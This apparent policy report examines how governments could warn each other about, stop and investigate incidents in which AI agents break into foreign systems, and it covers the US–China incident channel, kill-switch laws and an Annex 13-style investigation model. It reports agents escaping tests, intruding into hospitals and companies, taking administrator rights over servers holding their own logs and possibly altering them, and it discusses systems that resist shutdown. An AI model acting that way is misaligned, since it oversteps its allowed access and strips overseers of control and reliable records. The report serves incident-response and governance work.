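If the hospital is Australian, the best route is from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to the Australian Signals Directorate, which takes reports at any hour. The two agencies work together constantly, so the officer on duty has little reason to doubt that the message is genuine. The Directorate can telephone the hospital, which might start disconnecting its machines before dawn, while the US embassy informs the foreign ministry.

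No single route is best for a Chinese hospital. The American agency could write to China's national computer emergency team, whose technical staff could warn the hospital but have no authority to accept an assurance that Washington did not order the intrusion. The embassy could call the foreign ministry, which could receive that assurance but, as Karson and Koh point out, lacks the technical expertise to assess it. The presidential hotline would be faster, but only if Washington were willing to involve the president in an incident at one hospital and Beijing answered. A call on the Defense Telephone Link could not take place before Wednesday, and a fast intrusion would be long over by then.

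The recipients might also suspect a trick. A criminal could try to disrupt a Chinese hospital by sending a message in the American agency's name that tells it to shut down a particular system. The UN directory could help if both governments had working contacts in it, because each could check that the message came from the right office.

| Where the warning could stall | US to Australia | US to China |
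|---|---|---|
| The US government doesn't know | Likely, unless the developer reports voluntarily | The same |
| No one on duty | Unlikely at the Signals Directorate, likely at the victim's public inbox | Possible with a technical contact outside office hours |
| No AI expertise | The duty officer may need an AI institute to judge whether another copy could start up | The same, with no shared network of institutes to ask |
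| No agreed terms | Staff may file it as a software flaw, as Services Australia did | Officials may read it as an admission of an attack |
| Call refused | Very unlikely | Happened in 1999, 2001 and 2023 |

The first of these is the most serious for allies, because a government cannot use even an excellent line to warn them until the developer reports the incident. A US warning to China faces the same obstacle and several more. Carla Freeman observes that Chinese officials wait for the top leadership before communicating with Washington, which suggests that even a call they accept might not bring a useful answer for days. The two governments agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI incidents, which could reduce that delay once it works.

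Governments could agree on terms in advance with fairly little effort. Gomez and Machado argue in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* that triggers for international escalation work only if it is clear what counts as an incident and who holds which data at each stage. Thailand has suggested adding fields for urgency and confidentiality to the UN directory's example message. In an incident involving an AI agent, a field for whether the intrusion is ongoing would be at least as useful, because the hospital's first decision depends on it.

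### Why an unreliable line can still help

Calling the affected state takes the home state only a few minutes, even if nobody answers. An unanswered call still leaves a record of when the home state tried to give warning, which could later support its claim that it had nothing to hide. If the call goes through, the affected state may learn about an intrusion it would not have found by itself.

The calls that China refused or ignored also differed from this kind of warning. They followed events that were already public and had angered Beijing, and answering would have looked like a concession. A private message about an AI agent still inside a hospital's systems gives the recipient information it needs immediately, which is a good reason to expect a better response, but no known case has tested this between the United States and China.

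Some Chinese analysts compare crisis hotlines to seat belts that encourage a driver to speed. They argue that American ships and aircraft would operate closer to China if a call could always settle tensions after a collision. The same argument could apply to AI developers, who might take less care if their government could explain away each accident within the hour. But the affected state can accept a warning about an accident and still demand payment and repairs.

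Karson and Koh would put a new channel in civilian agencies, because political shocks may disrupt military ones more easily. The events of 2022 fit that view. But the hotline that went unanswered in 1999 and 2001 connected presidents, so civilian control alone does not guarantee an answer. The record of the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers suggests that regular use matters at least as much. Officials who exchange routine notices every week don't need permission from their leaders to open a message, and their government would have to decide to stop them.

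## The US–China channel for AI incidents

In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. With a working channel, an American official could warn a Chinese counterpart about a stray AI agent without involving the two presidents or giving 48 hours' notice of a call between defence ministries. By early December, neither government had announced that the channel was open.

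### From Woodside to Washington

According to the Los Angeles Times, Xi Jinping and his foreign minister appeared to want an emergency line for AI as early as 2023, when the United States and China met in Woodside, California, for their first high-level talks on the dangers of AI. Delegations met in Geneva in 2024 to follow up. Four people who attended told the newspaper that the Chinese side dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to US export controls, which restrict sales of advanced chips to China.

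Former American officials disagree about why China showed little interest in a channel. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, thinks Chinese officials see any American proposal to limit a technology as "a trap", and that loss of control seemed abstract to them because Chinese companies were concentrating on practical uses of AI. Daniel Remler, who took part in the Geneva talks for the State Department, doubts that the Chinese were as unaware of the risks as they claimed. The break-ins of 2026 should have made Beijing more interested in a channel if Sullivan is right, but Remler's view implies that China's indifference was partly a bargaining position, and Beijing could return to it.

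In November 2024, Biden and Xi met in Peru and endorsed the principle that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. The principle allows AI in nuclear command and control, although the Los Angeles Times describes it as an agreement to keep AI out. A country could use AI to interpret radar signals, for example, as long as a person decided whether to launch. According to The Straits Times, Lora Saalman of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute wrote in February 2026 that both countries showed signs of integrating AI more deeply into nuclear and related systems. The principle also gave the two governments no new way to tell each other about an accident.

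Sullivan urged the incoming Trump administration to continue the talks, but he says it did not seem particularly interested. That changed in the spring of 2026, after Anthropic introduced Mythos, a model whose ability to break into computer systems alarmed officials in both countries. In late April, three American researchers argued for cooperation on loss of control at unofficial meetings in Shanghai and Beijing. *Ahead of Beijing* (Kelly, Beall and Elmgren, 2026) concluded from these meetings that there was a basis for structured talks. Just before Trump's visit to Beijing in May, a senior US official said the two sides should set up a channel, but that its form was "yet to be determined".

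The two governments described different next steps after the Beijing summit, neither of which was a channel for reporting incidents. Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh report that China's foreign ministry announced an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of a "protocol" to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, and expected discussions to start within four to eight weeks.

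On September 20, Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reports that the proposal left out chip export controls. Beijing had not answered when Stanciuc wrote, but it agreed within a week.

### The September agreement in two versions

The White House published the American version, a fact sheet titled *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), online late on September 25. Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) reprints the fact sheet's passages on AI. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published the Chinese version, *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), on September 26.

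| | White House | Chinese foreign ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Status of the talks | The two countries "established" them | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of them |
| Subject | Risks and benefits of SI | Risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Channel | Agreement to establish one for "SI incidents" | Agreement to establish one for "AI incidents" |
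| Terminology | The leaders agreed to use "super intelligence" | No mention of this |

Apart from the names, the sentences about the channel are almost identical, so the two governments probably negotiated them together.

Trump wants American documents to use "SI" instead of "AI" because he thinks the word "artificial" makes intelligence sound "fake", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The Chinese foreign ministry replied that it "respects the US side's wording" (Mint, *US-China AI hotline?*) but kept using "artificial intelligence".

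The American term, "superintelligence" (SI), probably doesn't narrow the channel, because the White House is evidently using it as a new name for AI in general. Researchers usually use the word for systems far more capable than any human, so a literal reading would have excluded the agent that entered the Medicare portal.

A bigger problem is that neither version defines "incident". The Straits Times reports that Stephen Wu, an investment fund manager, asked whether the word means a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash, and who would be at each end of the line. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, adds that it is unclear what each side would tell the other.

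### What exists so far

Bessent said at a gala in New York on November 10 that the channel would give prompt notice of serious incidents involving each country's models (EconoTimes, *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models*, 2026). According to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026), he did not give a start date or explain how officials would handle the alerts. He also said the governments planned to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release.

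It would make more sense for a warning to come from the country whose company runs the AI agent, because that company can usually stop it. Assigning the duty by "each country's models" is awkward because a model and its users can come from different countries. In the GTG-1002 espionage campaign, Chinese hackers used an American model. A Chinese company could also build an agent on an American model that anyone can download, and the American developer might never learn what the agent had done.

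Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on November 19. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times (2026). The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed to involve humans in all military decisions that use AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him as saying that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement after the talks included this understanding. The public therefore has only Bessent's account, and nobody has explained what counts as "major".

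| Element | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI dialogue | Both governments agreed to it. The Korea Times took the November exchange to mean the Shenzhen meeting; whether officials also met separately is not established |
| Incident channel | Agreed in principle; in development, according to Bessent; no public start date |
| Definition of an incident | "Serious" incidents involving each country's models; no published criteria |
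| Offices at each end | Not public |
| Deadline for a warning | "Prompt"; no number of hours |
| Contents of a message | Not public |
| Duty to answer | Not public |
| Humans in military decisions | Bessent's account only |

In *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, Ng (2026) expects the two leaders to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. The meeting would be an obvious occasion to announce the missing details, but neither government has promised to do so.

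### Competing designs

Researchers have been more specific than the governments. Elmgren and Koh, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a US think tank, propose a voluntary channel for sharing only technical facts. Neither government could use it to assign blame or exchange intelligence.

The US State Department would run the channel with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body that has agreements with leading developers to test their models before release. China's foreign ministry would work with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's main AI regulator. This would give the diplomats on each side technical staff who could judge how serious a warning was.

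Elmgren and Koh define an AI incident as a discrete event in which an AI system's malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behaviour endangers life or property and requires an urgent, large-scale response. The Medicare breach would not have met this definition, and a case involving an agent in a single hospital might not either. Officials would rarely use the line if the threshold were this high, but Elmgren and Koh also want them to use it regularly so that it stays in working order. They therefore propose three tiers, so that officials could exchange routine information without declaring an incident. The tiers are based on the distinction that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, makes between sharing information, reporting an incident and responding to one.

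Clearly hostile acts by a state would go through other channels. Most accidents could still go through this one, because an intrusion of unknown origin is not clearly hostile.

In a later, broader proposal from IAPS, Godek and Elmgren recommend a standing AI Risk and Incident Dialogue in which officials would develop shared definitions, exchange information, set up notification procedures and review incidents afterwards. A coordinating group would oversee subgroups that include technical officials, cybersecurity specialists and people from industry.

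The reviews are probably the most useful addition. Under the earlier design, Washington could tell Beijing that an AI agent had entered a hospital's systems, but the two governments would have no regular occasion to discuss why it happened or what the developer had changed. Company engineers could answer those questions better than diplomats, which is a good reason to include industry.

Two other proposals come from a dialogue that the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have run since 2019. Tianjiao Jiang proposes a military hotline on which one government could tell the other that an AI operation was an accident. He combines it with red lines against letting AI independently decide to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems, and with protections for energy, finance and healthcare. He also wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control", because without one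 both governments could use the phrase while giving their machines very different amounts of freedom.

Melanie Sisson has proposed that only humans be allowed to start cyberattacks on critical targets. This would restrict conduct but wouldn't create a channel for communication. It would be hard to verify, since a commander might approve a whole class of attacks in advance and the victim could not see the approval. It would also do little about a company's research agent that gets into a hospital's computer systems without anyone having decided to attack it.

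Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre suggested an "international autonomous incidents agreement" for military systems in a 2021 paper for the Center for a New American Security, a US think tank. They modelled it on the 1972 Incidents at Sea agreement. Naval officers can see a robotic ship approaching, and agreed rules for its behaviour would help them predict what it will do next. Such rules would help less with computer intrusions, because the victim often doesn't notice an AI agent until it is already inside the system.

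| Design | Civilian or military | Voluntary or binding | Facts or also blame | Countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September agreement | Not specified; separate memorandum for the militaries | Not specified | Not specified | Two |
| Elmgren and Koh | Civilian | Voluntary | Facts only | Two, with room for more later |
| Godek and Elmgren | Both | Not specified | Facts, then a joint review | Two |
| Jiang | Military | Not specified | Facts and whether anyone authorised the act | Two |
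| Sisson | Limits cyberattacks by either state | A mutual limit; legal form not specified | No messages | Two |
| Horowitz and Scharre | Military | Agreed rules of behaviour | Mainly facts | Could include many |

A civilian channel suits the known break-ins of 2026, in which companies' agents got into the systems of other companies and civilian public bodies. But a misunderstanding would be most dangerous in a military network, and Chinese commanders might not rely on a message that reached a civilian regulator. If an American company's agent got into a Chinese naval supply system, Washington might send a warning through the civilian channel while the Chinese navy waited for a call on the military one. The two governments would need a rule for passing messages between the channels. China may find this easier to arrange, because its foreign ministry's arms control department already handles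 both AI and nuclear weapons. In Washington, the National Security Council, the State Department, the Pentagon and other agencies share the work.

If Washington had a binding duty to report every such intrusion within a day and said nothing, Beijing would have some reason to suspect a deliberate operation, whereas silence under a voluntary arrangement could mean almost anything. But the US government could not reliably meet such a duty today, because it often depends on developers to volunteer what they know. Elmgren and Koh accept that a government's limited knowledge of incidents at home could cause confusion, but argue that waiting for domestic reporting to mature could take too long. Kyle Chan thinks an arms control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely" for the foreseeable future. A voluntary channel is therefore the realistic choice for now, and the governments could add duties later.

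Leaving out blame makes it easier to send a warning early, before anyone knows who was at fault. But a channel limited to technical facts cannot help one government assure the other that no deliberate attack is under way, a problem Christopher LaRoche raised. The sender could include a short statement about whether its government was involved and leave fault and compensation to diplomats. This would be a small addition to Elmgren and Koh's design, and it would cover much of what Jiang wants from a military hotline.

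Two countries can agree on a procedure faster than a larger group can, but a US–China channel would not have helped Australia. Third countries may also be involved even when an incident is between the United States and China. Chinese developers rent computing power in data centres abroad, so a Chinese company's AI agent might be running in Southeast Asia when it breaks into an American hospital's computer systems. The Chinese government could question the company, but only the local authorities could order the data centre to shut down the machines, so the US government would need to know where they were.

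### A first notification

The form below is a made-up example, and neither government has published anything like it. Elmgren and Koh suggest basing a template on existing work, including the OECD's reporting framework for AI incidents, the AI Incident Database and a harm framework from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a US research centre. In the example, an American company's research agent has entered the records system of a hospital in Chengdu. The company reported this to the US government at 14:00 UTC on a Monday (9 a.m. in Washington and 10 p.m. in Chengdu).

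| Field | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Number and type | 001, first notice |
| Time sent | Monday, 14:40 UTC |
| Sender | Name and telephone number of the US duty officer, with an agreed code to prove the message is genuine |
| Urgency | Immediate; the agent may still be active |
| Victim | Name of the hospital and addresses of the affected machines |
| Event | An AI agent entered the patient records system without permission |
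| First and last known activity | Sunday, 20:15 UTC; Monday, 13:30 UTC |
| Operator | A private US company |
| Location of the agent | Rented servers in the United States and Singapore |
| Containment | The company stopped one copy at 13:40 UTC; it is still looking for others |
| Known effects | The agent read files; effects on patient care unknown |
| Immediate advice | Block the listed addresses, disable the listed account and keep all logs |
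| Government involvement | None known; checks of US agencies are not complete |
| Source of this information | The company's account; the US government has not verified it |
| Next update | By 20:00 UTC, even if there is nothing new |
| Permitted use | Share with the hospital and those helping it; do not publish |
| Legal effect | This notice is not an admission of liability |
| Reply requested | Confirm receipt and give a technical contact |

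The hospital's technicians could act on the addresses and advice immediately, without first deciding whether to believe the rest. The form leaves out how the agent escaped and what else it can do, because the hospital doesn't need to know this to disconnect a machine.

The entry on government involvement is the most delicate. It says "none known" because, 40 minutes after the company's call, no American official could honestly rule out a connection with any US agency. "None" would be more reassuring, but if Washington had to retract it the next day, Beijing would have less reason to believe its later notices. Washington can strengthen the statement in the promised update, once it has finished its checks.

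### Doubts about the channel

American sceptics worry that China would demand something in return for taking part. Remler wants Washington to approach AI diplomacy with "clear-eyed expectations", and the Los Angeles Times reports that many in Washington now think earlier agreements, including one on cybersecurity, disadvantaged American companies. Elmgren and Koh reply that neither side can use the channel as leverage if both believe they benefit from it about equally. They see signs that this is happening. The Trump administration issued an executive order on oversight of advanced models after Mythos appeared, and Xi has highlighted "technological loss of control" as a concern.

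That reply is plausible, partly because China agreed to the channel within days of receiving a proposal that did not include export controls. But the governments have not yet agreed on the details, and either could still ask for concessions before the channel opens.

A channel for reporting accidents could also be used for espionage. A notice might reveal what an unreleased model can do, and the reply might reveal even more. Suppose a state deliberately breaks into a network and then reports the intrusion as an accident. If the victim replies with a list of the machines it has checked, the attacker learns which of its other footholds are still safe. The recipient can limit this risk by confirming receipt, passing the warning to the hospital and answering further questions only after its own investigators have finished. The sender can limit its own exposure by describing what the agent did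 but not how the developer built it.

The dispute over chips could disrupt the channel, as it did the talks in Geneva. On November 16, the US Commerce Department issued rules restricting Chinese companies' access to advanced chips in overseas data centres, and China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. According to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), the rules took effect on November 19, the day of the Shenzhen meeting. A person familiar with the Chinese developer Moonshot told Reuters that without overseas computing power, the gap between its major releases could grow from about six months to more than a year. Beijing argues that AI safety should not become a pretext for technological barriers, and it can cite these rules as an example.

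The US and Chinese governments went ahead with their meeting in Shenzhen despite a dispute over chips, so they can evidently discuss AI safety during such a dispute. The next few months will be a harder test because their trade truce expires on January 10, 2027, and some data centre operators need US permission by February 17 to keep serving Chinese customers.

A related dispute over distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a more capable one, could also affect the channel. Anthropic and OpenAI accuse Chinese developers of distillation without permission. Moonshot has denied that the improvements in its Kimi K3 model came from distillation. If Washington reported such cases as incidents, Beijing would probably treat every notice as an accusation. Elmgren and Koh's rule against using the channel for wider disputes would exclude these complaints, and the governments would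 benefit from adopting it in writing.

Finally, officials in Beijing might not answer. Elmgren and Koh hope that the Cyberspace Administration could pass a warning to technical staff without first sending it to political superiors, but Carla Freeman's account of officials who wait for the top leadership suggests otherwise. Beijing could avoid this delay by authorising its duty officers in advance to confirm receipt and warn the victim. Neither step commits China to accepting the American explanation.

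Regular test messages would show whether the officers had that authority. If China answered the messages every week for a year and then stopped during a dispute, Washington could be fairly sure that the silence was a political decision and not a fault in the line.

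## Stopping the system and investigating the incident

After a warning arrives, the two governments must make sure every copy of the agent has stopped, preserve the evidence, and find out what happened. They depend on the company for most of this, and its government may have little power to make the company act.

### Who can switch the agent off

A developer that runs its own agent can end the run, cancel its passwords and take the model out of use. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the prototype model that had mainly driven the attack, and blocked its own researchers from using it. OpenAI had not stopped the attack, because it did not yet know that its agents were responsible. Wijk and colleagues found that the activity wound down after many agents' runs ended on July 12, but they don't know why so many ended at once.

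Switching off the model also doesn't remove what the agent has put on other people's computers. AISI needed GitHub's help to clean up after its own agent. A hospital would have to search its machines for unfamiliar accounts and programs, even after the developer had confirmed the shutdown.

When a customer runs an agent through a developer's service, the agent keeps sending requests to the developer's model. The developer can cut off the agent's access to the model by closing the customer's account or refusing certain requests. However, the customer's software may keep running, and the customer could connect it to another company's model.

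If a model's weights have leaked or its developer has published them, no one can shut down every copy at once. The authorities would have to find each machine running a copy and get its owner, or the cloud company that rents it out, to shut it down. In the meantime, victims may achieve more by blocking the agent from their own networks.

| How the agent runs | Who can stop it | What may continue |
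|---|---|---|
| By the developer | The developer | Copies it has not found; programs left on the victim's machines |
| By a customer, through the developer's service | The developer or the customer | The customer's software, using another model |
| From copied or published files | Whoever controls each machine | Any copy nobody has found |

### How Washington took two models offline

A government can act quickly if the developer complies. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, 2026, Anthropic received a US government order about its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order required the company to suspend access for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone within hours (Rozenshtein,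 *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026).

The government worried that people could bypass Fable 5's safeguards and use it for cyberattacks. Anthropic said the letter gave no details and that the weaknesses it had seen were minor. Neither side claimed that the models had attacked anyone on their own.

The Commerce Department lifted the order on June 30, after Anthropic agreed to a set of security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Fable 5 came back the next day, but Mythos 5 returned only for roughly 100 vetted US institutions. The Center for Data Innovation's *How Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority* (2026) treats that restriction as proof that the government had narrower options from the start. It argues that regulators should first let the developer repair the fault, next restrict particular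 capabilities or users, and order a global shutdown only if there is a credible risk of catastrophe.

The government did not publish the order's legal basis, but the most likely one is a 2018 export control law, according to Just Security, an online law journal. Under that law, the Commerce Department can impose a licence requirement on a company immediately by letter, as it has done with chip sales to China. Rozenshtein thinks it is far from clear that using a model over the internet counts as an export. The House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 to extend export controls to remote access, apparently because existing law did not clearly cover it.

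The order would be a poor way to stop a stray agent. It restricted who could use the two models, so American staff could presumably have gone on running them in internal tests. Several of the agents that broke into other organisations in 2026 came from such tests. The order also affected people who had nothing to do with the dispute. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned companies that had built the models into their software to expect interruptions. If a government switched off a model because one agent had broken into a hospital, other hospitals might lose a tool they were using.

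### A proposed power over runaway systems

U.S. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced a bill on July 23 in response to OpenAI's admission about Hugging Face, according to the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a developer to suspend an account, cut off users or shut a model down. The order would have to be proportionate to the incident.

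The developer would have to preserve the model's weights and operating records, warn users and confirm that it had complied. Officials would then verify its compliance, inspecting the site if necessary. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. Disobeying it could cost up to $20 million a day. Only companies that earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous year would be covered.

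An incident would qualify if unintended conduct by the AI killed at least ten people or caused $100 million in damage. The text doesn't require the victims to be American, so harm at a foreign hospital could count. Loss of control or concealment from a monitoring system would also qualify, even if nobody was hurt.

However, the bill excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Both the attack that prompted the bill and the Medicare breach arose from tests. The government could argue that an agent is no longer being tested once it enters someone else's network, since the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment. But the bill doesn't require a controlled environment for "other structured testing", so OpenAI could reasonably argue that the exclusion applied. Congress could close this gap by limiting the exclusion to events that stay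 inside the test environment.

### Powers in Europe, Britain and China

The EU's AI Act has a similar gap. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and to fine the provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, if it refuses. These powers apply wherever the provider is based, as long as it offers the model in the EU. But the Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, so it probably would not cover a prototype that OpenAI never meant to release.

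The UK has no specific power to switch off an AI model. In a severe emergency, ministers could make temporary regulations under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, including ones that ban particular activities. An incident involving one AI agent in one hospital would be unlikely to meet the threshold for using this power. The regulations lapse after seven days unless Parliament approves them, and after 30 days in any case.

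China's 2023 rules on generative AI let regulators suspend a provider's service and have foreign services blocked. The rules do not apply to systems that a company is developing but has not offered to the public. The government can also restrict network communications in a particular area during a major security incident. Gaps in the law may matter less in China, because a company there would find it hard to refuse even an informal request from the authorities.

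| Government | Main power | Does it cover internal tests? | Does it reach machines abroad? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Export controls; the Kill Switch bill would add shutdown orders | Export controls, only for foreign nationals' access; the bill excludes structured testing | Yes, through orders to American companies |
| EU | Restriction, withdrawal or recall of a model | Probably not before release | It can close the EU market to a foreign provider |
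| UK | Temporary emergency regulations | Possibly, in a severe emergency | No |
| China | Suspension of a service; network restrictions | Not under the generative AI rules | It can block foreign services and press Chinese companies |

### When the machines are in a third country

If an American developer's agent runs on rented servers in Singapore, the US government can deal with the developer, which can normally stop the agent from its own offices. American officials cannot go to Singapore and seize the servers without its consent. If a customer in Singapore is running a published model, the developer cannot help, and the affected state needs Singapore's government to act.

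In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), Ross Gruetzemacher of Wichita State University considers much worse situations, in which regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. The paper's framework separates accidents from cases where an AI system works against the people trying to stop it. For accidents, it recommends circuit breakers, automatic cut-offs like those that halt trading when a stock market falls sharply. If a system resists, officials would take increasingly severe steps and keep each one in place until they had verified that the danger was over.

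The framework has three levels of response:

- Class 0 disrupts at most a single data centre.
- Class 1 interrupts important infrastructure, such as regional cloud services or networks.
- Class 2 shuts down critical infrastructure on a large scale, including power, and would itself be catastrophic.

A government should move to a higher class of response only when the expected harm is comparable to the harm the response would do. By this standard, the break-ins of 2026 justified nothing above Class 0. Gruetzemacher also distinguishes containing a system from removing the threat, because a system that is only contained may start up again when officials lift the restrictions. For the same reason, a hospital should not reconnect its machines just because it detects no activity from the agent.

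Gruetzemacher writes that one of the framework's most significant limitations is that it doesn't discuss international coordination. No single country could manage a major incident spread across borders without cooperating with other countries or violating their sovereignty. The framework does mention shutdowns in several countries at once under agreed protocols, but it doesn't specify who would order them or what would happen if one government refused.

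### Asking another government for help

Under a voluntary norm that UN experts agreed on in 2015, a state should respond to appropriate requests for help when malicious cyber activity hits another state's critical infrastructure. It should also respond to requests to curb such activity coming from its own territory. The norm sets no deadline for responding. Because it refers to *malicious* acts, a home state could argue that it does not apply to an accident. The affected state can avoid this argument by asking for help with an intrusion of unknown origin, which is usually an accurate description.

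The Budapest Convention, a 2001 treaty on cybercrime, has about 80 members, including the United States and Australia but not China or Russia. Each member must keep a contact available at all hours to help with investigations. Through these contacts, one state can ask another to have a company preserve its data for at least 60 days, which gives the requesting state time to apply formally for access. This is probably the most useful existing procedure for an AI incident between members.

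But the network is for criminal cases, and the treaty's offence of illegal access covers only intentional acts. If nobody meant the agent to break in, the police may have no crime to investigate. Australia's federal police did not open a case over the Medicare breach, so there was no criminal investigation to support such a request.

States usually obtain data held abroad through mutual legal assistance, in which one country's authorities formally ask another's to collect evidence. A Council of Europe committee found in 2014 that replies normally took six to 24 months. A review group appointed by President Obama estimated in 2013 that the United States took about ten months on average to answer a request. Both figures are old, and urgent requests can move faster, but even one month is too long when an AI agent may still be active.

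Australia has had a quicker route since 2024, under an agreement that lets its authorities send orders directly to American service providers. Those orders cannot target American people or companies, so Australia could not use them to get OpenAI's records of its own agents. Voluntary cooperation is the fastest route, and OpenAI offered Services Australia a briefing and evidence in its first email.

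### Keeping the evidence

Stopping an agent quickly can destroy evidence, because restarting a machine erases whatever was only in its memory. The transcripts of the Hugging Face attack have gaps partly because the agents' temporary computing environments were reset. The hospital should therefore disconnect an affected machine, then copy its contents before cleaning it.

Delay can also make evidence less reliable. OpenAI collected the agents' messages on July 20, a week after the attack. By then, agents had broken into the company's own infrastructure and obtained administrator rights over the servers where the messages were stored. Wijk and colleagues thought it unlikely that the agents had significantly altered the messages, but could not rule it out.

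Companies may also delete records before anyone asks for them. Anthropic introduced a 30-day retention period for customer data with Fable 5, so that it could study attempts to get around the model's safeguards. OpenAI took about 54 days to find the Medicare access in its own files. If a customer's agent had done the same thing and the developer had kept the records for only 30 days, they would have been deleted by then.

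The affected state should therefore ask in its first reply for records to be preserved, even if it doesn't yet know whether it will need them. The request should cover the exact version of the model, the agent's instructions and actions, any human approvals, and the account and network records. The developer can keep all of this without handing anything over, so it has little reason to refuse while lawyers discuss access.

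### Who examined the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI investigated its own agents and said in its report that it hired outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate its key findings. METR and Redwood Research published a separate study, according to Fortune.

On July 29, Wijk and colleagues agreed with OpenAI on seven questions. Six were about the agents: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions and whether they worked together. OpenAI added the seventh, about whether the nature of the test had contributed to the agents' behaviour.

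The researchers could ask for data and interview staff, and they spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They could not search the company's systems themselves or run the model mainly responsible for the attack. On their first two visits, they worked from about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by looking for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out the limits of this sample, OpenAI invited them back and gave them nearly 1,200 transcripts chosen by a broader search, some of which they had already seen. The researchers then substantially revised their report. A foreign government that had received only the first batch would have understood the incident much less well, even though OpenAI was cooperating.

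OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published study except a general description of the study's scope and terms. Wijk and colleagues say the company removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise. They accepted free computing credits but no payment. They acknowledge that they knew a critical report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They stand by their findings, but a foreign government would have good reason to want investigators who don't depend on companies to invite them again.

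The agreed scope also left out much of what an affected state would want to know. Wijk and colleagues did not examine how far the agents had compromised Hugging Face, whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, or whether its planned repairs would prevent another attack. They did not see OpenAI's report before its release and did not check its claims. On these questions, the public has to rely mainly on OpenAI and the advisers it hired.

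METR has since called for outside experts to lead or review investigations into the worst incidents, with the ability to run the models involved and analyse their training data, according to The Decoder. The Center for AI Safety reports that Anthropic plans to let METR study break-ins by Anthropic's agents. Both arrangements would depend on the developer's consent. Public authorities can compel developers to cooperate, and Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI for documents about the attack.

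### How air accident investigators work

METR's researchers also posted *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* on the forum LessWrong, where a commenter called OpenAI's terms "extremely restrictive" and asked for "NTSB-level access". The NTSB is the US agency that investigates air accidents. Its powers come from American law, but countries have also agreed on how to investigate accidents together, in Annex 13 to the 1944 Convention on International Civil Aviation.

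Under Annex 13, the country where an accident happens leads the investigation. The countries where the aircraft was registered, designed and built, and the operator's country, may each send a representative with technical advisers. These representatives can examine the wreckage, see the relevant evidence and be present when investigators read out the flight recorders. The lead country should send a preliminary report within 30 days and publish a final one within 12 months if possible. The other countries can comment on the draft, and if the lead country does not accept their objections, they may have them attached to the report. The investigation's sole purpose is to prevent further accidents, and courts decide separately who was to blame.

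Under this rule, B would lead the investigation into the harm at the hospital, and A would send a representative along with engineers from the developer. B did not cause the harm, so it would have less to hide than Iran did when it led the inquiry into its own armed forces over flight 752, although B might want to play down the hospital's poor security.

The main difficulty is that B would have neither the developer's records nor the model, whereas the country that leads an air crash investigation usually has most of the wreckage. An AI version of Annex 13 would have to require A, and any country that hosts the servers, to preserve the records and the model and give B's investigators access to them.

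| Air accident | AI incident | What would have to change |
|---|---|---|
| Wreckage at the crash site | Records mostly with the developer | The home state must secure them and give access |
| Standard flight recorders | Each developer decides what to record | A common list of records, with a time for every action |
| Recorders built to survive a crash | An agent may be able to alter its own records | Copies stored where the agent cannot reach them |
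| Known designer, builder and operator | Developer, customer and cloud host may be in different countries | Each country needs a defined role |
| Investigators test parts and use simulators | Investigators can rerun the model | Supervised tests on isolated machines |

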